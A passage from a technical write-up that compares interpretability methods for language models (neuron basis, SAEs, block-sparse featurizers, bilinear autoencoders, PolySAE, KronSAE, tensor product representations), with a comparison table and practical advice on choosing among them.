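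Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of the dispute over meaning by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic judged by these inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

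A neuron in a gated layer is also a kind of product, with the multiplication on the input side and a plain sum on the output side, as in KronSAE. If most neurons are readable, networks with gated layers already contain a large dictionary of readable products that reconstructs the MLP layer's output exactly and needs no extra training. This dictionary does not decompose the activations that pass between layers, which also include the attention layers' contributions. But on an MLP layer, a learned decomposition should have to beat the neurons at some task.

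Shone and Dunlap (2026) give examples of such a task in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons based on the neurons' inputs and outputs. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The main comparisons for PolySAE, KronSAE and bilinear autoencoders use SAEs as the baseline and don't include neurons.

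### Which method to try

| Method | What it multiplies | Supervision | Cost | Largest model tested | Shapes it can express | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Nothing | None | Two weight vectors per latent | GPT-4 | Single directions, and curved shapes in patches | Edits to the weekday circle, steering |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Nothing | None | Two weight vectors per atom | Stable Diffusion XL, robot models | Any shape within a small subspace | Steering of images and robots |
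| Bilinear autoencoder | Two projections of the activation | None | Training compute grows with the square of the number of latents | Models with about 1 billion parameters | Slabs, ellipsoids and hyperboloids centred on the origin | None |
| PolySAE | Sparse latents, in the decoder | None | 2.7–7.8% more parameters than an SAE | Gemma-2-2B | Single directions, plus added vectors for combinations | Steering with linear atoms, none for the products |
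| KronSAE | Two smaller latents, in the encoder | None | 37.5% of an SAE's encoder vectors with lists of 4 and 8 | Gemma-2-2B | Wedges where two half-spaces overlap | None |
| Tensor product representation | Filler and role vectors | Fillers and roles for every input | One fit for each role scheme | Gemma-3-27b, with edits in GPT-OSS-20b | One arrangement of fillers, repeated in every role | Edits to single pairs, about 90% successful |

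Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects no single tool to work best for every part of a model. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he suggested something like block-sparse featurizers for the activations that pass between layers and weight decomposition for attention. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable as they are.

An SAE is still the sensible choice for a first look at which concepts an activation contains. It needs no labels, researchers have tested it on far larger models than any pair method, and its latents are easy to inspect one by one. On an MLP layer, it makes sense to look at the neurons first. If labeled examples exist, a classifier is usually better than an SAE or a pair decomposition at detecting a known kind of harmful text.

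Block-sparse featurizers are the better starting point for finding the shape of a concept, because they keep the sign of the activation and provide coordinates that one can edit. The published results come from vision and robot models, so anyone using these featurizers on a language model should first check that they recover the circle of weekdays, whose shape is already known. A bilinear autoencoder is worth trying when one wants to compare dictionaries without running any text, or suspects that a concept and its opposite lie on the same line.

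To test whether two particular features interact, one can start with an existing SAE instead of training a new dictionary. The test is whether the product of the two latents' values predicts the SAE's error x − x̂, after allowing for what each latent predicts alone. The controls would be products of unrelated latents that are active together as often as the chosen pair. If the chosen product predicts the error better than the controls do, there is an interaction that PolySAE's decoder could learn. For questions about the model's behaviour, the pairwise formulas that Ma and colleagues fitted to its outputs are more direct.

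Tensor product representations are the method to use for questions about order or grammatical role, if one can write down the roles beforehand. The fit should either have too few dimensions to store every pair separately or leave several pairs out. KronSAE is mainly for people who train many large dictionaries on stored activations.
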